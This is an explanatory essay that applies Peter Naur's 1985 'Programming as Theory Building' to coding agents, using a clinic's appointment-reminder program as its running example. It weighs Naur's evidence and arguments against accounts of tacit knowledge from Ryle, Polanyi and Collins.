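# Programming as Theory Building and the Limits of Writing Down Intent for Coding Agents

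## What does a coding agent have to work from?

Programming as theory building is the view that a programmer's main product is an understanding of the program, which the code and its documents cannot fully convey. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur proposed this view in 1985 and called the understanding a theory. He was writing about people who inherit a program and have to change it. Coding agents now do much of that work. Training gives a language model broad knowledge of programming, but an agent's information about a particular program comes only from the texts it can find and whatever it can learn by running the code.

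A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results until it judges a programming task done. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and examines the source code of eleven such systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The smallest is about 100 lines long, most of it a loop that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. People still set the task, review the result and remain responsible for what the software does (*Agentic Programming*, 2026).

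### One task from request to finished change

Suppose a clinic has a program that texts patients before their appointments. Patients who move an appointment have been getting two reminders, one for the old time. A developer opens a coding agent in the program's folder and types: "Patients who reschedule get two reminders. Fix it."

The model receives much more than those eight words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what comes before them in Codex: a system message, definitions of the tools the model may use, OpenAI's base instructions for that model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer or the project, and the name of the working folder. The request comes last, and the input doesn't yet include any of the clinic's code.

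The model can reply with a message to the developer or with a request to use a tool, for instance to search the folder for the word "reminder". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Each new prompt in Codex contains the previous one word for word, with the latest step added, and this growing text connects one step to the next.

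The search finds one file that schedules reminders and another that handles bookings. The agent reads both and finds that moving an appointment creates a new reminder without cancelling the old one. It runs the existing tests, which pass because none of them covers a moved appointment. It then writes a test for that case, sees it fail, changes the booking code and runs all the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying, in which each result informs the next step. The run ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, such as "Moving an appointment now cancels the old reminder." Anthropic warns that if nobody has given the agent a check it can run, only the agent's own judgement determines whether the work is finished.

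Agents spend more of their steps reading than writing. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared models on 110 real programming tasks using the same harness. Claude Opus 5 took about 48 actions per task, of which 28% were file reads and 13% were edits. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 13, with nearly the same split. The two ran at different effort settings, and raising the older Opus 4.8 from low to extra-high effort in Claude Code increased its actions from 31 to 54. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Majgaonkar and colleagues also found that agents spend more of their activity finding their way around a project's files than writing the change.

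The eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined search for code by matching text and file names and by parsing the code's structure. They also pick up certain documents automatically. None of them searches by similarity of meaning. If half of the clinic's code calls a reminder a "nudge", a search for "reminder" will miss that half, and the agent has to find it through some other clue.

### What the session keeps

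All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. The window is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. According to Anthropic, most current Claude models can take a million tokens. The repositories in one recent benchmark averaged 3,337 files. At a hundred lines a file and ten tokens a line, a repository of that size would be about 3.3 million tokens, so an agent works from the parts it chose to read. When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from early on.

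A session is one run of an agent. When it ends, the agent keeps only what it or the developer saved outside the model. In the clinic's case, the edited code and the new test survive. But suppose the agent first planned to delete the old reminder from the database, then found a monthly report that counts cancelled reminders, and so marked the reminder as cancelled instead. That discovery was only in the context window, so the next session starts without it, and the next agent may well delete the reminder.

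A developer can get round this by reopening a saved session, and Claude Code also writes notes for itself about corrections, preferences and project decisions that it could not work out from the code. According to Anthropic, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever is less, at the start of each session, but the notes stay on one machine. These features are useful, and they work by giving the agent another text to read. The essay *Long-running Agents* describes the underlying condition with a comparison borrowed from Anthropic, in which a project's engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

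### The texts an agent may find

The code is the one text that is certain to be there, and a machine can run it. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) emphasizes that code can be executed and its result compared with the world, whereas a claim in prose needs somebody or something outside the text to check it. Tests can be run too. A test is a small program that runs other code and compares the outcome with an expectation somebody wrote down, so it records what somebody wanted in one case.

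Comments sit in the same files as the code but are prose. "Sends one reminder per appointment" can stay above a function for years after it stopped being true without causing an error. The commit history is a log of every past change, with a message from whoever made it, and it also records reasons mostly in prose. A good message explains why the change was necessary, but many contain only "fix bug".

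An instruction file is a standing document in a repository that an agent reads when it works there. The usual name is AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The format's own site, AGENTS.md, describes it as a README for agents and counts more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. After the episode with the monthly report, the clinic's file might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

- Run the tests with `make test`. They need a local database.
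- Message templates live in `messages/`.
- Never delete rows from `reminders`. Mark them as cancelled.
- Ask before you change anything that texts a patient.
```

Real ones are longer. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) collected 138 tasks from repositories that had such files, and the files averaged 641 words. It found no general gain in success from them.

Agents load these files automatically, in slightly different ways. Codex starts with the developer's personal file, then adds the files it finds from the project's top folder down to the current one, up to a default limit of 32 kibibytes. Files closer to the current folder come later and override earlier ones, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code starts by loading files from the current folder and the folders above it, then loads files from a subfolder when it works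 on something there. If it finds no CLAUDE.md, it reads AGENTS.md. GitHub's agent accepts both filenames, as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced.

Loading an instruction file only adds its text to the model's context. Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions, especially when they are vague or contradict each other. A team that wants to rule something out has to use a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output.

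The last kind of document is the specification, which sets out what a program or a change should do, in prose or in a formal language. Many repositories have none. The clinic's might include:

```
Reminders

1. The program texts each patient once, 48 hours before
   the appointment.
2. If a patient moves an appointment, the program cancels the
   old reminder and applies rule 1 to the new time.
```

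### How benchmarks score agents

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from benchmarks that run tests, a method that spread with SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects. In Gloaguen and colleagues' formal description, each task has four parts: an issue *I*, which describes a bug or a new feature; the repository *R* as it was before anyone addressed the issue; a set of tests *T*; and a reference patch *X\**, the change that the project's developers made. The agent gets *I* and *R* and returns its own patch *X*. The benchmark applies *X* to the repository, giving *R* ∘ *X*, and runs *T* on the result. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its success rate is the percentage of tasks solved.

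*T* contains two kinds of tests. New tests must fail on *R* and pass on *R* ∘ *X\**, which shows that they detect the change. Older tests from the project are also included if they pass with the reference patch applied, so an agent that fixes one thing and breaks another gets no credit.

The method is easy to repeat and leaves little room for opinion, but it checks only what the tests exercise. In the benchmark by Gloaguen and colleagues, the tests ran 75% of the changed code on average and 2.5% in the worst case. A patch that deleted the clinic's old reminders would pass any set of tests that only counted text messages. A pass also gives little information about how the agent produced the patch. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents. The agents in each pair shared a harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other, but every pair differed measurably on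 at least two of six aspects of how they worked, such as the number of actions or how often they ran tests.

What the agent is given to read matters more for the question of intent. Many of the original reports were too vague to test against, and some pull requests (the proposed changes) had no description at all. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore had a language model write a fuller description of each task, averaging about 212 words, that specified the expected behaviour. The model could see the reference patch but was instructed not to reveal the solution. This is a reasonable way to make a fair test, but it means the agent starts with the developers' intent already worked out and written down. A high score on such tasks is good evidence that an agent can carry out a well-described change, and weaker evidence that it can handle a request like "Fix it."

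### Facts, rules and intent

A document for an agent can convey facts about the program, rules for working on it, and the intent behind it. "Message templates live in `messages/`" is a fact that an agent could check by looking. An agent can't find some other facts this way, such as the clinic's phone contract allowing 500 messages a day, if nobody put them in the repository. "Never delete rows from `reminders`" is a rule, and a reviewer can usually tell from the change itself whether an agent followed it.

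Intent is what the people responsible for a program want from it, including reasons and priorities they may not have stated. For example, the specification sets reminders at 48 hours before an appointment. If a patient moves an appointment to tomorrow morning, that time has already passed, and the two rules do not settle whether the program should send the reminder at once or skip it. If the clinic chose 48 hours so that it could offer cancelled slots to people on the waiting list, the program should skip the reminder, because it would come too late for that and the patient has only just picked the new time. If the clinic mainly wants to stop people forgetting, the program should send it. The agent has to choose without knowing the clinic's reason, because the specification doesn't include it.

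One sentence can contain more than one of these. "Never delete rows from `reminders`, because the monthly report counts cancelled ones" adds a fact and a piece of intent to the rule. These make the rule more useful because a reader can work out where it stops applying, such as in a scratch database that no report ever counts. Anthropic's tool for trimming instruction files also proposes keeping rationale, along with pitfalls and unusual conventions, and cutting whatever the agent could derive from the code, such as folder layouts and architecture overviews.

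*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a group at OpenAI, three engineers at first and later seven, who built a product of about a million lines, all written by agents. They assumed that whatever an agent cannot reach while it runs "effectively doesn't exist", including chat threads and anything people know but haven't written down. So they moved as much as they could into the repository, including design documents, product specifications, and plans with decision logs. They had tried one big instruction file, but it crowded out the task and went stale, so they replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that works as a table of contents. The product gained hundreds of users inside the company. Lopopolo adds that nobody yet knows how the architecture of such a system holds together over years.

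That remedy assumes that everything people know about a program can go into a Markdown file if somebody makes the effort. Naur argued that some of it cannot be written down. The clinic's agent could have the code and its tests, a careful commit history, an instruction file that includes the reasons, and a specification that covers tomorrow morning's appointment. What would a reader of all these texts still lack that the people who built the program have?

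## What did Naur claim, and on what evidence?

Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that such a reader lacks a theory of the program. The nine-page essay began as a lecture in Copenhagen in August 1984. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur took this use of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and it can include building a theory while doing something as ordinary as planning where to put the furniture in a room.

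Naur argued against what he took to be the usual view, that programming means producing a program and certain other texts. If this text production view is right, a team that hands over complete texts has handed over everything that matters. On his own theory building view, the texts are secondary. He used "programming" broadly, to mean matching some activity in the world to operations a computer can carry out. Because the world keeps changing, this includes all later changes to a program. Much of his argument depends on including those changes, since a good text might well be enough if the work ended at delivery.

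Naur knew programming at first hand. He trained as an astronomer before becoming a programmer at the Copenhagen firm Regnecentralen, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science*. In his Turing Award lecture, *Computing Versus Human Thinking* (2007), he recalled helping to define the programming language Algol 60 and designing a compiler for it with Jørn Jensen. The evidence in his 1985 essay is mainly two stories about large programs, the first about a compiler.

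### The compiler

A compiler translates code written in a programming language into instructions that a computer can run. A group that Naur calls group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well on computer X. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language, L + M, on computer Y. It decided to start from group A's compiler, and the two groups signed a contract under which group B would get the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

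Group B worked out how to add M and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that were already part of the compiler's structure and were discussed at length in its documentation. Group B instead proposed patches to that structure that, in Naur's words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". Members of group A spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions that fit within the existing structure. With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

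Naur gives no technical details, but a hypothetical example can illustrate this kind of mistake. Suppose a compiler has one table listing how much memory each kind of statement needs, and all the later stages of translation use that table. A programmer who understands the design adds a new kind of statement by adding a row. One who doesn't might instead write a special case into each later stage. Both versions translate the new statement correctly, but after twenty additions made the second way, the compiler is mostly special cases.

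Other programmers in the same organization later took over group B's compiler, without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that "amorphous additions" of many kinds had made the structure entirely ineffective.

Naur concludes that the program text and its documentation failed to carry some of the most important design ideas. The first part of the story is decent evidence for this. Group B was highly motivated and had more written material than most people who inherit a program, and it still went wrong on important points. The documentation covered the facilities that group B overlooked, so missing information wasn't the problem. Naur thinks that reading about a structure doesn't teach anyone to recognize when to use it, and he may be right. But the documentation may have been long and badly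 organized, or group B's programmers may have been in a hurry or less able. Naur has no comparison group, such as one that received better documents. Group A was also judging proposals to alter its own design, and designers tend to like their own designs.

Group A's advice did work. The documents it wrote beforehand had failed to get its understanding across, but when it had a concrete proposal to look at, it could explain, presumably in words, what was wrong and what to do instead. This is consistent with Naur's later statement that a person with a theory can produce presentations of it in response to questions or demands. But it narrows the claim, because group A could state the relevant piece of its knowledge when somebody's mistake showed which piece was relevant. A coding agent that shows its plan to a developer who knows the program is in much the same position as group B, while one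 that works alone from the repository is closer to the programmers who came later.

The ten-year sequel is weaker evidence. Compilers may well accumulate clutter over ten years even when their designers stay, and Naur doesn't compare this one with a compiler whose designers stayed. He also doesn't say whether the later programmers had any help from group B, which must have learned something about the design by then.

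### The monitoring system

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production in real time. The company that made it adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. When they diagnosed a fault, they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text. They could not think of any other documentation that would be useful.

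Other groups of programmers were responsible for particular installations. They received the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff on how to use the system, but they still regularly had difficulties. When they consulted the fault-finding programmers, it usually turned out that they had not adequately understood the documentation, and the fault-finders easily cleared up the problem.

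Two sets of people dealt with the same system, so this case looks more like a comparison, but they differed in almost every way that could matter. One set had years of full-time practice and had been around for the design, and the two had different jobs. The case shows that long work on a large program gives people knowledge that others did not get from its documents, but it is poor evidence that nobody could have written that knowledge down. The fault-finders could imagine no useful document, but that is weak evidence because people who already know a system do not need its manual. The operating groups had personal guidance as well as documents and still struggled. Naur would probably answer that instruction in using a system is very different from working on it beside the people who built it.

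Naur draws a limited conclusion from the two cases. He writes that "at least with certain kinds of large programs", adapting and correcting them depends on knowledge held by programmers who are closely and continuously connected with them. He says that the experience in each case was either his own or came from people with first-hand contact, but he doesn't say which, and he gives no company names or dates. Wyssusek (2007), in *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"*, credits Naur with drawing on practical experience and counts this as empirical evidence. The two cases are empirical evidence, but not much. In his Turing lecture, Naur described theory building as a major result of empirical studies of programming that he had published since 1972. Those studies may have given his view more support, but the essay doesn't cite them, so a reader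 of the essay can't tell how much.

### What the programmer knows beyond the documents

Naur names three areas in which a programmer's knowledge goes beyond anything in the documents. The clinic's reminder program can illustrate them.

One is how the program relates to the world. The programmer can say what each part of the code corresponds to outside the computer, and whether and how the program handles a given thing in the world. A developer at the clinic knows that a row in `reminders` stands for a text that some patient will get. She also knows that the receptionist telephones patients who have no mobile phone, so the program contains nothing about them. Most of the world is irrelevant to any given program, and Naur holds that only someone who "understands the whole world" can decide which part is relevant. That is an exaggeration, but nobody could learn about the receptionist's phone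 calls by searching the clinic's code.

Another is why each part of the program is the way it is. A programmer may justify a choice with a design rule or a calculation. But somebody had to choose that rule and judge that it applied, and according to Naur this judgement always rests in the end on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge. Even if the clinic wrote down that it chose 48 hours because of the waiting list, a new developer might not know how much the waiting list matters compared with, say, complaints from patients about getting texts too early.

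Many programmers recognize this and still wonder whether the fault lies with the documents. A working programmer who blogs at emptysqua.re half agrees with Naur in *Programming as Theory Building*. He has found that no amount of documentation gives his colleagues what he knows about his own designs. But he also admits that his design documents stop changing as soon as a dozen reviewers stop arguing, so they record where the argument ended and were never meant to guide newcomers. He thinks a guide written afterwards might carry more of the theory, and neither of Naur's cases rules this out.

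The last area is meeting a new demand. The programmer has to see how the demand resembles what the program already does, and the relevant resemblance is between things in the world. Naur argues, following Ryle, that no set of rules can capture this resemblance.

### Several correct changes

Meeting new demands matters most to Naur, because he proposed his view largely to make sense of program modification. He says everyone agrees that people will want to change a program once they are using it, partly because using it gives them ideas. They also tend to expect the changes to be cheap, but he finds little support for this in other complicated products. Hardly anyone modifies a television set, and demolishing a building and starting again often costs less than altering it. Program text is easy to edit, but that makes changes cheap only if editing is the main expense. For Naur, the hard part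 is seeing how similar the new demand is to the existing program. Coding agents have greatly reduced the work of editing, but if he is right, the cost of changes that suit the program need not have fallen nearly as far.

Building in options ahead of time helps only a little. The clinic could make its 48 hours an adjustable setting, but somebody would have to design, test and describe that setting, and whether it was useful would depend on what the clinic wanted later.

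The central observation in this part of the essay is that programmers can usually make a given change in "many different ways, all correct". Suppose a doctor falls ill and the clinic wants the program to text that day's patients. One developer adds a new kind of message to the existing scheduler, which already enforces the clinic's limit of 500 texts a day. Another writes a separate script that looks up the patients, applies its own copy of the limit and sends the texts. Patients get the same messages either way, and both versions would pass a benchmark's tests. But if the clinic signs a new phone contract and somebody changes the limit only in the scheduler, the script will go on using the old one.

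Naur would say that the first change extends the program's theory naturally and that the second is an unintegrated patch. He argues that words such as "simple" and "well structured" compare a program with other programs that would behave identically but that nobody wrote. Those alternatives exist only in the programmer's understanding, so only someone who has the theory can tell whether a change fits.

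That last step goes too far. A careful reviewer new to the clinic's program, or a simple tool, could notice two copies of the same limit. Group B's mistakes sound harder to catch, because a reviewer would have needed to know what the existing facilities were for. Some bad changes are probably visible to any competent reader, and others only to people who know the program well. The essay doesn't show how common each kind is.

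Naur also says that in a sense only the program changes and never the theory, because anyone who has the theory is already prepared for the kinds of demand that may come up. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. If the clinic asked for reminders to go to a patient's carer as well, the developers might learn something about their own program that none of them had thought of.

### Life, death and revival

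If the theory is an essential part of a program and exists only in people, then the condition of a program depends on who is looking after it. Naur introduces three terms for this:

- A program is *alive* while a team that has its theory controls it, and in particular controls all changes to it.
- It *dies* when that team dissolves. It may continue to run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can give an intelligent answer.
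- *Revival* is the rebuilding of its theory by a new team.

Naur argues that a program can outlive its first team if newcomers take over the theory in time. Reading the code and documents is not enough. Newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn an instrument mostly by playing under supervision. They should also discuss how the program relates to the world and what it leaves out. Passing on the theory is somewhat difficult even for a living program, because team members differ in background and some will inevitably be replaced. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a study of how developers experience progress, builds on Naur and treats the theory as something a team shares. Several developers in the study described staying aligned with their team as part of their momentum, although the researchers had not asked about teams.

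In the essay's most quoted sentence, Naur writes that program revival, meaning rebuilding a program's theory "merely from the documentation", is "strictly impossible". He adds that this will rarely matter, since it is "hardly conceivable" that anyone would give the job to programmers with no knowledge of the original team's theory. Even so, he advises attempting revival only in exceptional situations, because it is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original and so conflicts with parts of the program text.

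Naur describes revival as both impossible and expensive. These claims are consistent if he means that a new team can't recover the original theory from documents alone, but can, at great expense, arrive at some theory that more or less suits the code. He suggests instead that the team discard the existing program and solve the problem afresh, since it would otherwise feel torn between loyalty to an obscure old text and its own developing ideas. He says starting again is more likely to produce a viable program, at no higher cost and possibly a lower one. He offers no figures for this, and neither of his cases involves a team that started again.

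Programmers still argue about this advice. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, Goedecke calls Naur "dead wrong". He argues that large systems contain thousands of odd cases that users depend on, so a team can replace such a system only piece by piece, which requires being able to change the old code. He has taken over abandoned codebases himself by following one operation from beginning to end, then working outward with careful changes until he could work effectively with the whole codebase. He allows that Naur may have had much smaller programs in mind. The GCC compiler, for example, grew from about a hundred thousand lines in 1987 to over fourteen million in 2015. But he disagrees with Naur's claim that entirely dead programs rarely need reviving.

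In CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026), the programmer Jani Hartikainen replies that Naur never denied that people can learn an unfamiliar codebase. But on this reading, they cannot recover the thinking that originally went into it. Hartikainen does say that Naur's advice to rewrite is extremely idealistic for today's large systems, and suggests applying it to single components.

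This reading fits Naur's text, which mentions a revived theory that differs from the original, and it makes "strictly impossible" much less alarming. A team that inherits a program usually needs to understand it well enough to make changes that fit, not to recover its predecessors' exact thoughts. Goedecke's experience suggests that people can sometimes get that understanding from the code, given time. Hartikainen goes further, proposing that anyone who knows web applications in general already knows some of the theory of any particular one. If that counts as having the theory, hardly any program is ever entirely dead, and a language model would qualify too. Naur more probably meant some acquaintance with what the particular team had in mind.

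### No right method

Naur's view also led him to reject programming methods, which many of his contemporaries saw as the cure for late and faulty software. He had helped edit the report of the 1968 NATO conference that made "software engineering" a common phrase. According to Wyssusek, the hope was that programming would become an orderly process like other branches of engineering. Naur used "method" to mean a set of work rules that prescribe what programmers do, in what order, with which notation, and which documents they produce at each stage. An instruction file that requires an agent to write a plan, a specification, tests and code, in that order, would be a method in this sense.

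Naur objects that a theory has no natural parts and no natural order. A person who has one can present it in various ways, depending on the question. So no fixed sequence of steps, each ending in a document, can amount to building a theory, and a team could complete every step without understanding its program. He concludes that "there can be no right method" for the main activity of programming.

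Naur rejects the argument that programming should follow a method because science does. Citing the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and the biologist Peter Medawar, he says that working scientists do not follow one. He still thinks methods are useful in teaching, because the quality of a programmer's theory depends on knowing model solutions, techniques for describing and checking programs, and ways of organizing complicated systems. But the programmer has to decide which of these to use and when. Naur concludes that companies cannot treat programmers as easily replaceable parts and should give them permanent positions with a status like that of engineers or lawyers.

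A second reply is that published reports show methods succeeding. Naur answers that nobody seems to have done a sound study of this, which would need controlled experiments, and that most reports merely describe a technique and recommend it. This is a reasonable standard, but his own two cases don't meet it. He comes close to describing a suitable study when he discusses Östen Oskarsson's 1982 thesis on a large commercial system. The thesis, as Naur summarizes it, recorded in detail how a considerable number of changes affected the program's modules. Naur complains that it doesn't consider how long the project's 500 programmers had been working on the system. With that information, somebody could have checked whether the people who had known the system longest made the changes that fitted it best.

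Even a good result from such a study would support only the modest version of Naur's claim, that programmers who know a program well have useful knowledge its documents lack. Naur also claims that nobody could ever express a program's theory, relying on an argument he took from Ryle. By the time of the Turing lecture he had turned against Ryle as well, listing him among the philosophers whose statements about mental life he considered "void of empirical support".

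## Why would a programmer's knowledge resist being written down?

Naur's claim that nobody could express a program's theory is easy to confuse with two weaker ones. Any of the three could explain why a new developer at the clinic lacks something that her colleagues know:

- *Nobody wrote it down.* Everyone at the clinic knows that the phone contract allows 500 texts a day. Writing takes effort, so the number isn't in the repository.
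- *Somebody wrote it down, but the reader can't recover it.* A design note describes the scheduler at length. The new developer reads the note and still writes a separate script, much as group B overlooked facilities that group A had documented.
- *Nobody could write it down.* Her colleagues see at once which requests belong in the scheduler, and no text could pass that ability on.

The remedy depends on the cause. If nobody made the effort to write the knowledge down, the team can write more. If readers can't recover it from what is already written, the team needs better documents or better prepared readers. But if nobody could write it down, the team has to keep the people who have it.

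### The argument in five premises

Naur's case for the strongest claim is spread over several pages of his essay. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Having the theory of a program includes knowing how to do things with it, such as making a change that fits.
2. Nobody can do such things well just by following rules, because choosing and applying a rule also takes skill.
3. Making a change that fits depends on seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
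4. Nobody can state criteria for that resemblance.
5. If nobody can state something as rules or criteria, nobody can express it in a document.

It follows that no document can express the theory of a program. Naur never states premise 5, but he relies on it. He argues that nobody can put a theory into rules, and three pages later he writes that it "could not conceivably be expressed", treating the two claims as equivalent.

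### Ryle's regress

Premises 1 and 2 go back to Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case, such as that the German for "knife" is *Messer*, from knowing *how* to do something, such as tie a reef knot. For him, knowing how requires more than doing a thing well. The person must also apply standards to what they are doing, so that they notice their slips, repeat what worked and learn from other people's examples. Ryle wouldn't call a good clock or a trained seal intelligent, even though the clock keeps time and the seal performs its tricks perfectly, because neither applies such standards.

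Ryle was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person acts intelligently only by first considering a suitable rule or fact and then acting on it. He objected that people can also consider things well or badly. A man who sees somebody drowning might call to mind a recipe or a rule of logic, which would be a stupid thing to consider. So if every intelligent act needs an earlier act of considering, the considering needs one too, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle added that even a suitable rule is general and can't fit every detail of a case. A soldier doesn't become a shrewd general by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

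Something similar can happen to an instruction file. Suppose the clinic's file contains the rule "Send every text to patients through the scheduler", which sends texts in hourly batches. The clinic then opens a website where patients log in with a code sent by text. Nobody wants to wait an hour to log in, so a developer adds "except urgent texts". The reader then has to decide whether a message about this afternoon's cancelled appointments is urgent. Another sentence could settle that, but its words would need judgement too, so at some point the reader has to apply a rule without a further rule for applying it.

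Philosophers still disagree about how much the regress proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* traces one version to three assumptions: that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, that doing anything draws on knowing how, and that people must contemplate a proposition before they can use their knowledge of it. Carl Ginet rejected the last assumption in 1975. Someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob will open the door, and acts on this knowledge without stopping to formulate it. Another version assumes only that using a piece of knowledge requires knowing how to use it. Defenders of the view that Ryle attacked reply that using knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action. They add that if using knowledge does take know-how, then using know-how should too, so Ryle's own view would face a regress.

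Ginet's reply is convincing for someone leaving a room, but it doesn't help much with documents. A developer who has just read an unfamiliar rule can't yet act on it without thinking. She has to work out whether it applies and what it requires in her case, and she can't get all of that from the page. Still, people cook from recipes every day, even though recipes don't teach them to judge when an onion is soft. The regress supports only the modest claim that a reader may fail to understand what somebody wrote. It gives no reason to expect that a particular reader will fail, and it doesn't show that the knowledge is impossible to express.

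Some of Ryle's examples fit the weakest of the three claims better. People argued well and badly long before Aristotle wrote down rules of correct reasoning, and they fished well and badly before Izaak Walton gave advice on angling. In both cases, somebody eventually wrote down a useful part of the practice. Ryle also describes a wit who makes good jokes but can't give a recipe for them. That could mean that no recipe exists, or only that nobody has worked one out yet.

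Naur repeats the regress from Ryle's book in one sentence and takes the word "theory" from the same book. But Ryle thought that people normally put the theories they construct into sentences, even if they mostly say them silently to themselves. So Ryle's notion of a theory can't be why Naur thinks a programmer's theory can't be put into words. His reason must be the argument about resemblance.

### Seeing a resemblance

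Naur takes his example from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A person can know the central law of Newton's mechanics, that force equals mass times acceleration (*F* = *ma*), without having the theory. The law doesn't specify which force to put in. For a pendulum whose weight has mass *m*, the force along its path is −*mg* sin *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* is the angle of the string from the vertical. For a planet of mass *m* at a distance *r* from a star of mass *M*, the force is *GMm*/*r*² towards the star, where *G* is a constant. To make much use of the law, a student has to see that it applies to both the pendulum and the planet, even though their formulas look different, and be able to recognize further cases.

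Programmers face similar decisions. If the clinic wants to text patients invitations to a flu vaccination, the invitations are like reminders in that they go to many people and can wait for the next batch. But the patients have no appointment yet, so the code for cancelling reminders is irrelevant. To decide where the new code should go, a programmer has to judge which of these similarities and differences matter. Premise 3 therefore seems right, at least for changes that the original developers didn't plan for.

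Premise 4 is harder to assess, because Naur supports it only with comparisons. He says that nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, any more than for those between human faces, tunes or tastes of wine. Some resemblances between requests do have simple criteria. One is "Anything that counts towards the 500 texts must go through the code that enforces the limit", which would have prevented the separate script. Phones now recognize their owners' faces, though nobody wrote criteria for this. Engineers trained the software on photographs, which produced a very long list of numbers that determines which faces match. In a sense those numbers are criteria, though no person could use them to recognize a friend. Naur may therefore be right about criteria that people could write and use, but his claim that criteria are impossible in principle to express now looks doubtful.

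Even if premise 4 is true, premise 5 doesn't follow from it, because two of Naur's three comparisons are with resemblances that people can record without stating criteria. Nobody can say exactly what makes two tunes sound alike, but a composer can print a tune with five variations, and a musician who plays them will hear what they share. Photographs can record the resemblance between a family's faces. The third comparison, the taste of wine, is different, since nothing on paper conveys it to somebody who has never drunk any.

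### Tacit knowledge and its kinds

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, coined the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know without stating it. Charles Lowney, writing in the Polanyi Society's journal in 2011, quotes Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is a cyclist who can't explain how she balances. Polanyi also held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, so even a complete manual depends on its reader's tacit knowledge. Like the regress, this explains how a reader can fail with a good text, but not how much the writer could have written down.

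In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) describes a skill that physicists did not pick up from written accounts. They set a small cylinder of sapphire vibrating and measure how long the vibrations take to die away. Part of the skill is finding a support for the crystal that absorbs no energy. A group at Moscow State University reported very long times about twenty years before any Western laboratory matched them, in the summer of 1999. According to Commoncog, a website about expertise, the physicists had detailed published specifications. But a group in Glasgow succeeded only after a member of the Russian group came to its laboratory and worked with it for about a week.

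Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, and the visit shows that the Glasgow physicists could acquire that knowledge quickly. Collins lists several ways such knowledge becomes routine. When scientists meet, things that weren't obvious to one of them become obvious. As their science advances, they may also discover that something they had always done without noticing was important, and can then pass it on without meeting.

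In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which he defended in the same issue of the Polanyi Society's journal:

- *Relational* knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize what the other person needs to hear. People can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.
- *Somatic* knowledge is tacit because of the limits of the human body. Scientists could in principle make it explicit, for instance by building a machine that does the same thing.
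- *Collective* knowledge depends on judging what is appropriate in a particular society. Collins thinks that nobody can make it explicit, as far as anyone can foresee. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, he argues, but it can't judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

Knowledge of the clinic's phone contract is relational, and a sense of which text messages patients would find intrusive is probably collective. Somatic knowledge hardly matters in programming. If Collins is right, only collective knowledge supports the claim that nobody could write the knowledge down, and he allows that some future science of society might make it possible to write down even that kind.

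The physician Stephen Henry, reviewing Collins's book in the Polanyi Society's journal, offers a little evidence that much tacit knowledge is of the ordinary, relational kind. He and his colleagues had shown doctors and patients recordings of their consultations and asked them to comment. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, in this case things that people had failed to notice at the time. This was one study of medical visits, and Henry applied Collins's categories when it was mostly finished. Collins also points out that the three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them. If he is right, the fault-finding programmers in Naur's second case, who could imagine no useful document, could not tell whether their knowledge was inexpressible or just unsaid.

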